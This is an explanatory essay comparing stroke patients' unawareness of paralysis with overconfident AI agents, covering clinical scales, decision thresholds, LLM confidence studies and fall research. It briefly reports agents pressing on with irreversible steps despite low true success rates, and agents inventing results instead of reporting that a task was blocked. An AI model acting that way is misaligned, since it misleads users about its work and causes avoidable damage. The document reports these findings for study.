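# Practical consequences of unawareness of deficits, from patient falls to overconfident AI agents

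## What unawareness of a deficit means in patients and in AI agents

A person who cannot move one arm and one leg after a stroke may say that they can walk, and may then get up to try. This condition is anosognosia, unawareness of one's own illness or deficit caused by brain damage or brain disease. People with head injuries, dementia or certain psychiatric illnesses can be unaware of their difficulties in a similar way, and may drive, manage money or turn down help because they believe they still have abilities they have lost. AI agents are AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. They sometimes make an outwardly similar error when they overestimate their chance of success and go ahead.

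### Anosognosia

Unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body is called anosognosia for hemiplegia. In *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) describe how patients with the condition say they can raise the paralyzed arm, stand, walk or even climb stairs. When an attempt fails, they often deny that anything is wrong or claim to have made the movement. A man described in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* had no complaints after his stroke and could not understand why nobody helped him up to walk. When asked whether he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right and shook it. Other patients report false memories. In *Restoring awareness*, Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014) give the example of a patient who claims to have just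 walked to the bathroom and to be too tired now to demonstrate it.

Joseph Babinski, a French neurologist, coined the term "anosognosia" at a meeting of the French Neurological Society in June 1914. His patients were paralyzed on the left side of the body after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Azouvi and Peskine (2012), in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, quote his account of a woman whose intellect and feelings seemed largely intact. She never mentioned the paralysis, and when he asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as if he had spoken to someone else. Arnold Pick had probably reported unawareness of a paralyzed left side as early as 1898. Babinski also asked whether the disorder occurs only after damage to the right hemisphere, which neurologists still debate.

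Unawareness of weakness on one side of the body occurs mostly, but not only, when the right half of the brain is impaired. The best-controlled evidence comes from the Wada procedure, in which doctors inject a barbiturate into one carotid artery to switch off half of the brain for a few minutes. Azouvi and Peskine cite a series of 31 people who had the injection on each side. Thirty denied that their left side was weak after the right-sided injection, and 15 denied weakness on the right after the left-sided one.

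In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Aimola Davies, White and Davies treat anosognosia as a failure of belief, a mismatch between a patient's estimate of their abilities and the real impairment. They distinguish this from a failure of experience, in which the patient does not feel or see that the limb has stayed still. A patient with no feeling in the arm may still work out from other evidence that it does not move, while one who vividly feels each failure may not remember it. They also distinguish belief about the impairment from belief about its consequences. Their example is an 89-year-old woman who, six months after a stroke, rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her, although she could get around only in a wheelchair.

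Whether patients deny their paralysis is an imperfect guide to whether they will try to get up, which matters for safety. Gabriel Anton observed in 1889 that a patient may admit the paralysis and still try to walk. The Stroke Association, a British charity, tells patients that they may try to walk even if they know that their leg does not move. Conversely, Azouvi and Peskine describe people who deny any weakness but never try to leave the chair on their own.

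Anosognosia often accompanies unilateral neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space after brain damage, but each can occur without the other. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, point out that most patients with both still deny their weakness when an examiner shows them the weak limb on the side they do attend to. In their own patients, unawareness was associated with loss of position sense, neglect and disorientation, and it was significantly more common in those with both neglect and loss of position sense. Unaware patients thus tend to have more deficits than aware ones, which complicates any claim that unawareness itself harms them.

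The term has long been used for more than unawareness of paralysis. In *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026) list stroke, traumatic brain injury, Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia nervosa, and doubt that a single mechanism explains them all. Specialists in brain injury usually use the broader term "impaired self-awareness", which also covers people who only partly underestimate their deficits. In *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) report that 30% to 50% of people with a moderate to severe traumatic brain injury have impaired self-awareness, but that 76% to 97% show at least some degree of it in the early period after the injury, typically the first year. In *The neurological implications of metacognition*,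 Hulbig (2026) reports unawareness in 20% to 30% of people with early Alzheimer's disease or the mild cognitive impairment that can precede it.

### How common it is after stroke

Published rates of anosognosia for hemiplegia range from about 10% to over 50%. After damage to the right hemisphere, *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reports a range of 13% to 58%, while *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) gives roughly 20% to 30%. Much of this variation has little to do with real differences between patients.

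Much of the variation in reported rates of anosognosia comes from the time since the stroke. Vocat and colleagues examined the same patients repeatedly and found anosognosia in 32% at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months. Other studies also found lower rates later on. With the same questionnaire, the Copenhagen Stroke Study found 36% among newly admitted patients with right-hemisphere strokes, while a French study of rehabilitation units, where patients arrive later, found 17%. Besharati and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the decline, though nobody knows how much, is an artifact, because people who are asked the same questions repeatedly can learn the expected answer.

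The definition matters as well. Many studies use a four-point scale that Edoardo Bisiach's group published in 1986:

- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis in reply to a general question about their health.
- 1: the patient mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limb.
- 2: the patient acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it.
- 3: the patient never acknowledges it.

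The measured rate of unawareness depends heavily on whether a score of 1 counts. In a study of 128 people with acute stroke that Aimola Davies and colleagues discuss, 12 (9%) scored 2 or 3. Another 17 scored 1, and counting them would raise the rate to 23%. They probably should not count, because 16 of them had named another symptom first and admitted the weakness as soon as the examiner asked about it. According to Simioni and colleagues, the range for right-hemisphere damage falls to between 10% and 32% when researchers exclude scores of 1.

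Reported rates of anosognosia also depend on whom researchers test. Vocat and colleagues screened 337 patients with right-hemisphere damage and enrolled 58, leaving out those without significant weakness of the left arm and those too confused or agitated to assess. Their 32% is therefore a rate among patients with paralysis, and the share of all stroke patients would be lower. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, so studies that rely on interviews leave out patients who cannot follow them. Simioni and colleagues describe a direct test of this effect in 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. A spoken interview excluded 22 of them and detected anosognosia in 10% of the rest, while a test with drawings excluded only 12 and detected it in 40% of the rest.

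### Three levels of awareness

Rehabilitation specialists also want to know when a patient becomes aware. Sigala and colleagues describe an influential scheme by Crosson and colleagues that arranges awareness as a pyramid. Intellectual awareness, at the base, is the stored knowledge that one has a deficit and an understanding of what it implies. Emergent awareness, in the middle, is noticing a problem while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness, at the top, is foreseeing that a problem is likely before one starts.

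Beccherle and colleagues apply the scheme to paralysis. A patient with only intellectual awareness can report having had a stroke, and may know what deficits a stroke can cause, but keeps claiming to move the arm even after failing to do so. A patient with emergent awareness notices the problem when trying to move, and one with anticipatory awareness knows without trying that the action is impossible. Finding out by trying is harmless when tying a knot, but a patient who tries to stand may discover the problem too late to prevent a fall. Kim and colleagues single out emergent awareness as a safety risk that needs its own therapeutic approach.

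In Crosson's pyramid, each level of awareness requires the ones below it. Sigala and colleagues compare this with a later model by Toglia and Kirk, who reject the fixed order. On their account, a person may catch errors as they happen without stable knowledge of having a deficit. The same person may also judge their ability well on one task and badly on another, depending on how familiar or complex the task is and how much feedback it gives. If Toglia and Kirk are right, a patient's sensible answer at the bedside is weak evidence of how that patient will judge a flight of stairs at home.

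### Measuring the gap

Clinicians use a four-point scale to record whether a patient admits a deficit, and a discrepancy score to measure how far off the patient's estimate is. The score is the gap between the patient's rating of their own ability and the rating by a clinician, a relative or a test. A typical instrument, the Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment, shows drawings of 12 everyday actions that need both hands or both legs, such as tying a knot or walking upstairs. The patient rates the difficulty of each from 0 (no problem) to 3, and someone who knows the patient's real abilities rates the same actions. In *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022), the patient's eldest daughter and the physiotherapist did this together. Subtracting the patient's total from the other person's gives a score between −36 and +36. Zero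 means the totals agree, and a positive score means the patient overestimates their ability. A patient whose ratings total 5 and whose caregiver's total 25 scores 20. By the cut-offs that Beccherle and colleagues list, a score under 3.8 counts as aware and one above 16 as severe anosognosia. The test also includes one-handed and impossible actions to catch people who answer without regard to the question.

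The score can never exceed the caregiver's total, because a patient cannot give a total below zero. Someone with a mild weakness whom the caregiver rates at 10 cannot reach the severe range, however mistaken they are. A high score therefore requires a substantial disability, and a study that links high scores to bad outcomes has to show that the disability itself does not explain those outcomes. The score also assumes that the caregiver's rating is correct, but caregivers can misjudge too.

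### AI agents and their estimates

An AI agent asked to repair a program may read and edit files, run tests, and use the results to choose its next step. Any of its edits can break something that worked before. Researchers ask the agent, before it starts or partway through, to estimate the probability that it will succeed, and then record whether it did. This estimate is the counterpart of the patient's self-rating.

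Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's predicted success rate exceeds its actual success rate. An agent whose estimates average 80% but that completes 55% of its tasks is overconfident by 25 percentage points. This measure is the closest equivalent of the discrepancy score, and like that score it reduces a lot of information to one number. Two other properties are better indicators of whether the estimates are useful.

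Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means discrimination is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

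Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both succeed at the same five.

| | Estimate for each of the 5 successes | Estimate for each of the 5 failures | Average estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 35 points | 1.0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the tasks it rates at 50% succeed, but its estimates don't show which half. Agent B is badly calibrated, because the tasks it rates at 80% all fail. A person who knew Agent B's record could still avoid every failure by setting a threshold at 85% and giving every task rated below it to someone else. No threshold would separate Agent A's successes from its failures. But Agent B is more dangerous if its estimates are taken at face value, because the user would let it attempt all ten tasks.

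Patients can also make both errors, overrating themselves and misranking tasks. The errand choice test described by Beccherle and colleagues comes close to a clinical measure of discrimination. Patients see a one-handed task, such as combing their hair, beside a two-handed one, such as folding a sheet of paper, and say which would be easier in their present condition. Of 73 people with brain damage, 31% gave distorted answers, although the patients judged how complex the actions were as well as healthy people did. Some patients did well on this test and badly on the drawings with ratings, or the reverse, as one would expect if the two errors are separate.

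The comparison between patients and agents requires only that both have a gap between their estimated and actual ability, and that this gap affects what they do next. It doesn't assume that the gap has the same cause in both, or that an AI model is conscious. A stroke patient's belief was true until the stroke took the ability away, whereas an agent that overrates itself may never have had the ability. An agent's "belief" about its ability can simply mean the probability of success that it states, or the one implied by its choice to go ahead, and anyone can check either against the results. The three levels of awareness apply to agents in the same limited sense, as an agent's general description of its limits, its detection of a failed step and its forecast before starting. These have to be measured separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on the others.

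## How a wrong belief about one's own ability leads to harm

A wrong belief about one's own ability does harm when it changes a decision. A patient who wrongly thinks they can walk comes to no harm while they stay in the chair, and an agent that overrates itself at a task does no harm if nobody gives it that task. Whether the belief changes a decision depends on what the patient or agent stands to gain or lose, and on what else they could do.

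### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose an actor believes that an attempt will succeed with probability p. Success brings a gain B, failure brings a loss C, and the best alternative, such as asking for help or doing nothing, is worth V. On the actor's own estimate the attempt is worth pB − (1 − p)C. A rational actor goes ahead when this exceeds V, which happens when

p > (C + V) / (B + C).

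The idea is familiar in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives that threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the formula above with H in place of C and V set to zero. Pauker and Kassirer also included a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should order a test first. Someone unsure of their own ability can often test it first too. A patient can try to lift the leg before standing on it, and an agent can try a change on a copy of the files.

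Suppose that B = C = 1, and that help raises the chance of success to 90% but reduces the payoff by 0.4. Asking for help is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.70. If the loss from failure is 10 instead (C = 10), asking is worth 0.9 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.5. Doing nothing is now the best alternative, so V = 0 and the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Loss from failure (C) | Threshold | Believed chance | True chance | What the actor does | Expected result |
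|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Asks for help | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.35 | Attempts | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.35 | Does nothing | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.22 | Attempts | −7.58 |

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on two coding agents that overestimated their success. One gave an average estimate of 0.73 after doing the work, but its actual success rate was 0.35. The other gave an average estimate of 0.99 before starting, and its success rate was 0.22.

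The actor that estimates its success rate at 0.65 is overconfident by 30 percentage points but loses nothing, because it asks for help, as it would if it knew its true rate. An overestimate does damage only when the threshold lies between the true rate and the estimate. The expected damage, compared with taking the best alternative, is then (B + C) times the distance from the true rate to the threshold. When C is 1, this is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 for the actor that estimates 0.73. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the damage does not depend on the size of the overestimate, so a discrepancy score alone is a poor guide to the expected harm.

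Raising the loss from 1 to 10 stops an actor whose confidence of success is 0.73, but not one whose confidence is 0.99. A large possible loss deters only actors who recognize it and are not close to certain of success. Someone who is completely certain will go ahead however large the loss, provided that success is worth more to them than the alternative. Warning a patient how bad a broken hip would be is therefore unlikely to help if the patient is certain they won't fall.

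Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula gives wrong results when the probabilities and outcomes depend on each other, as they would if the weakness that makes a fall more likely also makes it worse. They also add a term for how heavily a person weighs harms against benefits. A patient who climbs the stairs knowing the risk may value independence highly, and an observer who counts every risky attempt as unawareness would misclassify them.

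### Whether actors follow their own estimates

People do not always act on their stated beliefs. Cocchini et al., in *Unawareness and distorted perception of task difficulty*, describe a 1995 experiment by Ramachandran in which patients unaware of their paralysis consistently chose a two-handed task with a larger prize over a one-handed task, as they would if they expected to manage it. But they also cite later work in which such patients held back from activities that are dangerous for someone with paralysis. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes similar cases as implicit awareness, a partial knowledge of the disability that coexists with denial. For these patients, p, the estimated chance of success, should be inferred from what they do rather than what they say.

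The evidence on AI models is also mixed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the models estimated their chance of success and decided whether to accept. Their estimates were too high, but they acted sensibly on them, accepting almost every contract above a certain estimate and declining almost every one below it.

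Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers. Models earned one point for a correct answer, got nothing for abstaining, and lost up to 100 points for an error. At the 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. Models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, although GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, averaged only 67%. When the researchers applied the threshold for each penalty to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and counted answers below it as abstentions, its average loss at penalties of 10 or more, scaled to the size of the penalty, fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

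These two results are compatible because the stakes in Barkan and colleagues' contracts never changed. A model with a fixed cut-off would look rational there and still fail Wang and colleagues' test. Models may do better when they don't have to work out the cut-off themselves. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and the models abstained more as that level rose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues had proposed giving models both the cut-off and the penalty, by telling them to answer only if they are more than t confident because an error loses t/(1 − t) points (three points at t = 75%). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to follow such targets, after an earlier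 method had failed to produce different behavior at different targets.

### Before, during and after the attempt

Before acting, a person or AI agent can decline, ask for help or run a safe test. Harm is usually easiest to prevent at this point, but that depends entirely on how well the person or agent predicts their own performance. A patient who does not foresee a problem has no reason to call a nurse, and an agent that puts its chance of success near 100% on every task has no reason to pass any of them on.

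A person or AI agent that has begun a task can still stop if it recognizes that something is going wrong. Patients with severe anosognosia often don't recognize this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of how agents fail at long tasks, reports that agents tend to take intermediate results as confirmation of an early assumption when they should be checking it. Even when an agent becomes less confident, the change may not help it tell whether it is failing. Kaddour and colleagues found that two of their three agents usually lost confidence as they worked, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

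Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzed an agent that can hand a question to a stronger model partway through its reasoning. He proved that, with the right threshold for handing over, the average loss from misjudging when to do so is at most the penalty for a wrong answer times the average error in the agent's self-estimate. He then simulated failures that produce the same signals as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% with no such failures to 85.7% when they made up 30% of all failures. The agent also handed over fewer questions (37% instead of 47%), although it needed help just as often. Changing the threshold cannot recover these cases, because their signals are the same as those of successes.

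Partway through a task, stopping may also have become worse than continuing. Suppose the actor in the second row of the table learns halfway through that its true chance of success is 0.35, and stopping at that point has a value of −0.60. Continuing has an expected value of −0.30, so the actor should finish, even though it should never have started. A patient halfway across a room may be in this position.

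After the attempt, someone can still limit the damage and prevent a repeat. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's actions change files or systems and may be impossible to reverse. If an agent makes an unchecked assumption at the second step, later steps build on it, and an early irreversible action can rule out some repairs. Repair also requires someone to notice the failure. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a change to the qutebrowser web browser, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly named the main risk. A second agent built on the same model reviewed the finished patch, found its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. Similarly, a patient who believes they have just moved the arm sees no failure to learn from.

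### Three kinds of false belief

A person or AI agent that attempts a task that will probably fail may be wrong about its own ability, about whether anyone could do the task, or about the surroundings and how an action will affect them. For example, a patient who decides to walk to a shop may be wrong about whether their leg can support them, whether the shop still exists, or whether the floor is dry. Only the mistake about the leg is anosognosia. A single estimate of success combines all of these judgments, so an estimate that is too high does not show which judgment is wrong.

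*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a task can be done from whether a particular agent can do it. In one task, the agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. A stronger agent would fail too, so the right response is to report the problem rather than hand the task over. Some obstacles are visible from the start, but others appear only during the work, so it is reasonable to start the task but not to continue once they appear. In a baseline test, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks, but in only 26 did it earn full credit by abandoning the task for the right reason without inventing a result.

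An agent that has all the ability it needs can still do a task badly if it has false beliefs about its surroundings or the effects of its actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that relies on a software interface that does not exist. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents that had ignored what they observed succeeded markedly more often when researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the record of the task. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that learn by writing notes to themselves. One had noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted that note, it built taller towers.

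### What would show that unawareness itself does the harm

Unaware patients may have more accidents than aware ones without unawareness being the cause. To test whether it is, researchers can compare aware and unaware actors who have the same deficit and the same opportunity to act. The strongest test changes only the belief, in a single actor. The block-stacking experiment comes close to this, but it concerns a belief about an action rather than about the agent's general ability.

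Kumaran and colleagues similarly manipulated confidence in the model Gemma 3. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished its high-confidence from its low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked on 500 multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers therefore rose from about 14 to 43, and right answers from about 20 to 50. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the two changes roughly cancel out. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the net loss more than triples, from about 117 points to 381.

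Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of the effect on abstention to the shift in confidence and another 26% to a change in the rule for acting on confidence. These two causes may not be fully separate. The researchers built the pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent willingness to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in most of its comparisons, stated confidence was a better guide to whether a model would answer than to whether the answer was right. Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a decision the model is already inclined to make.

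A comparable experiment on patients might be possible. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, discuss ways of altering awareness by stimulating the balance organs or the brain. Cold water in the left ear can make a patient acknowledge the paralysis for a few minutes, so researchers could offer the same choice of tasks before and during that time. However, the stimulation can also reduce neglect, so a safer choice would not prove that awareness caused it.

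Most clinical studies have to compare different people, who differ in more than awareness. The severity of the weakness can bias the result in either direction, because a weaker patient is more likely to fall on standing up but may be unable to stand at all. Neglect, which often accompanies anosognosia, could also explain a fall. A patient with neglect may know exactly how weak their leg is and still trip over a footrest on the side they do not attend to. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* suggests that unawareness of paralysis may be one instance of a general tendency to be unaware of problems caused by right-hemisphere damage. If so, a patient who is unaware of their paralysis may also be unaware of their neglect.

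Impulsive patients may get up before considering whether they can, and correcting their belief about their ability would not stop them. AI models can also fail without a false belief. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving around a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it.

Supervision is harder to deal with. Nurses who know that a patient is unaware may watch that patient more closely and prevent falls, so unawareness could look harmless on a well-run ward. A study should adjust for precautions that staff take on their own initiative, but not for help that patients ask for. Asking for help is one of the main ways awareness would protect patients, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

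## Falls

Falls are common after a stroke, whether or not patients know about their weakness. Yelnik, Dekimèche and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Taking Behaviour and Executive Functions*, cite rates of 8.5% to 13% in acute stroke units, 16% to 37% during hospital rehabilitation, and 45% to 73% in the six months after the stroke or discharge. Canadian Stroke Best Practices, a national guideline, cites a rehabilitation study with 7.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days. At that rate, a ward of 30 patients would have a fall every four or five days. Almost two-thirds of the falls in that study happened within two weeks of admission, and patients fell most often during transfers, such as moving from a bed to a chair.

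Patients who are unaware of a weakness may neither ask for help nor take the precautions that make moving alone less dangerous. For example, a patient who cannot lift the left leg and wants to go to the toilet can press the call button and wait, if they know about the weakness. Even if they are too impatient to wait, they would probably hold the bed rail and lean on the stronger leg. A patient who does not know about the weakness may stand up alone, without the walking frame, and put equal weight on both legs.

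Unawareness of a deficit may also delay a patient's correction of a movement already under way. Byrd, Jablonski and Vance (2020), in *Understanding Anosognosia for Hemiplegia After Stroke*, describe theories in which the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with feedback from the limb. If the comparison fails, a patient may mistake an intended step for a completed one. They warn that patients with anosognosia tend to ignore precautions, for example by walking without assistance, but acknowledge that the relationship with falling is not well understood.

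### The Paris study

Yelnik and colleagues first asked 74 doctors, therapists, nurses and caregivers how much each of nine cognitive symptoms would change the risk of falling for a hypothetical 65-year-old who is paralyzed on one side after a stroke and walks with a cane. Each answer of "slightly increased" added 0.3 points to a symptom's score, "increased" added 0.6 and "greatly increased" added 0.9, for a maximum of 66.6 across all 74 answers. Anosognosia scored highest, at 57.6. Difficulty understanding speech scored only 13.5, and difficulty producing it 9.3.

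The researchers then examined the records of 108 stroke patients from a rehabilitation department in Paris, none of whom could walk alone on admission. Staff had entered every fall in a register as it happened. Twenty-five patients (23%) had fallen, 11 of them more than once.

| Disorder | Staff score (maximum 66.6) | Among 25 fallers | Among 83 others | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
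| Anosognosia | 57.6 | 13 | 3 | 16 (2.4 to 106.7) |
| Acting hastily | 49.5 | 16 | 7 | 13.3 (3.1 to 56.2) |
| Inattention | 49.8 | 23 | 31 | 8.3 (1.6 to 43.0) |
| Perseveration (repeating an action that no longer fits) | 24.9 | 19 | 23 | 4.9 (1.4 to 18.0) |
| Unilateral neglect | 49.5 | 15 | 17 | Not significant |
| Confusion | 56.1 | 4 | 3 | Not significant |
| Apragmatism (difficulty organizing purposeful action) | 2.4 | 9 | 12 | Not significant |

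Of the 16 patients with anosognosia, 13 fell (81%), compared with 12 of the other 92 (13%), so their risk was about six times as high. The crude odds ratio is much larger, at (13/12) ÷ (3/80), or about 29. Odds ratios exceed risk ratios when an outcome is common, so the adjusted odds ratio of 16 does not mean that unaware patients were 16 times as likely to fall.

The interval around the adjusted figure is very wide, mainly because only three of the patients who did not fall had anosognosia. If five had, the crude odds ratio would have been about 17, and if two had, about 44. The data are consistent with a moderate or an enormous effect, but not with no effect. The model also estimated the influence of five variables, including anosognosia, from only 25 fallers. A common rule of thumb is to have ten cases of the outcome per variable, and with fewer cases this kind of analysis tends to exaggerate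 odds ratios.

Patients who fell stayed in the department for an average of 122 days, compared with 49 days for the others. A longer stay gives a patient more time to fall, and patients who stay longer are usually more disabled. Anosognosia was still associated with falling after Yelnik and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, general independence in daily activities, loss of feeling, and loss of half the visual field. However, a bad fall can lengthen a stay, so the adjustment may have controlled for a result of falling. Counting the days until each patient's first fall would have avoided this problem.

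The retrospective design causes other difficulties. The researchers counted a patient as having anosognosia if therapists were treating it, based on a specialist's report. Every patient had a neuropsychological examination, which limits bias, but staff may still have looked harder for unawareness in someone who had already fallen. More seriously, the register did not always give the cause of a fall, so it cannot show how many of the 13 unaware fallers had stood up alone, believing they could walk, and how many slipped while a therapist was helping them.

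Yelnik and colleagues propose that risk-taking behavior, including the kind that comes from unawareness, multiplies the physical risk of falling instead of adding to it. Suppose a patient with mild weakness has a 5% chance of falling and one with severe weakness has a 20% chance. If unawareness adds 10 percentage points, the risks become 15% and 30%. If it triples the risk, they become 15% and 60%, and staff should worry most about unaware patients with severe weakness.

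This is plausible, since believing that one can walk is harmless to someone who can. But the Paris odds ratios do not test it, because the usual form of logistic regression, the statistical method behind them, assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. A test would have to compare the effect of unawareness in patients with different degrees of weakness. The pattern must also fail for the weakest patients, because someone too weak to get out of bed cannot act on the belief that they can walk.

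### A prospective study that found no link

*Anosognosia for Hemiplegia and Falls After Stroke* (Byrd, Strang and colleagues, 2023) measured awareness with the Visual-Analogue Test, the set of drawings that patients and caregivers rate separately. It found no statistically significant relationship between falls and either the presence or the severity of anosognosia. Its method was better than the Paris study's in two respects. It was prospective, and it directly measured the gap between the patient's view and the caregiver's, whereas the Paris researchers relied on a diagnosis in the records.

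The study also found, incidentally, that clinicians had charted every patient as aware of their physical limitations, although the test showed that this was wrong. Such entries matter because some hospitals use them to predict falls. According to Yelnik and colleagues, an item on whether the patient overestimates or forgets their limitations makes up 12% of the Morse Fall Scale, a widely used checklist. If nurses mark every patient as aware, that item cannot distinguish between patients. Byrd and colleagues suggest adding part of the drawing test to the routine assessment.

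### Why the results might differ

Sample size could explain part of the conflict. Suppose that a quarter of the patients on a ward are unaware of their paralysis, and that 32% of the unaware patients fall, compared with 16% of the rest. The odds ratio is then about 2.5, close to the lower end of the Paris interval. A study would need roughly 280 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the proportions were 81% and 13%, as in Paris, about two dozen patients would be enough. A small study could therefore easily miss a doubling of the risk, but would probably not miss an effect as large as the Paris estimate. The simplest explanation for both results is that unawareness raises the risk, but by much less than an odds ratio of 16 suggests.

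The drawing test may also obscure the relationship between unawareness and falls. Since only severely disabled patients can get a very high score, the patients on a ward with the largest gaps in awareness may have little opportunity to fall. The Paris sample had fewer such patients, since staff expected everyone in it to walk at least with help.

Some patients deny their paralysis but act as though they know about it, a mismatch that Kim and colleagues describe as common. These patients would score as unaware on any test that relies on what they say, but they would still wait for the nurse before getting up.

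The time of the assessment also matters, because someone who is unaware of their paralysis when tested may know about it by the time they fall. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) followed 29 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, and anosognosia resolved within a week in 68% of those affected. But it persists in some patients. *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2001) tested people about a month after their stroke and still found it in 28% of those with right-hemisphere damage and 24% of those with left-hemisphere damage.

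Close supervision may also have hidden a real danger by preventing falls among unaware patients, though it is hard to say how far this applies to Byrd and colleagues' study. Clinicians there charted every patient as aware, so they presumably did not watch any of them more closely for being unaware. But they may have watched the weakest patients more closely, and these would include many of the unaware ones. In Paris, where staff considered anosognosia very dangerous, extra supervision might have made the measured association with falls smaller than the true effect.

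Neglect is a more serious rival explanation. Chen, Noce and colleagues (2025), in *Prism Adaptation Treatment May Reduce In-Hospital Falls Among Individuals With Spatial Neglect*, reviewed the records of 3,020 people in rehabilitation after a stroke. Of the 1,489 with neglect, 173 fell (12%), compared with 103 of the other 1,531 (7%). After adjustment for age, sex, length of stay, and cognitive and motor function, patients with neglect fell at 1.44 times the rate of the others. The Paris study found no significant independent effect of neglect, but it had only 25 fallers, too few to rule out an effect of this size. Chen and colleagues did not adjust for awareness of paralysis, and Yelnik and colleagues do not list neglect among their adjustments for anosognosia, so neither analysis separates the effects of the two conditions.

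A patient may also be aware of the paralysis but unaware of the neglect. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* reports that, of 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, while only two showed the reverse. A test for awareness of paralysis would classify those ten as aware, but they might still walk into a door frame on the left because they see no need to check that side. Unawareness could therefore contribute to falls without being detected in a study of anosognosia for hemiplegia.

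Haste is just as difficult to separate from unawareness. In Paris, 16 of the 25 fallers acted hastily, compared with 7 of the 83 other patients. Only haste and a longer stay distinguished repeat fallers from those who fell once, though this comparison rests on very few people. Inattention was even more common among the fallers, affecting 23 of the 25, so at least 11 of the 13 with anosognosia must also have been inattentive.

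### Misjudging balance and walking

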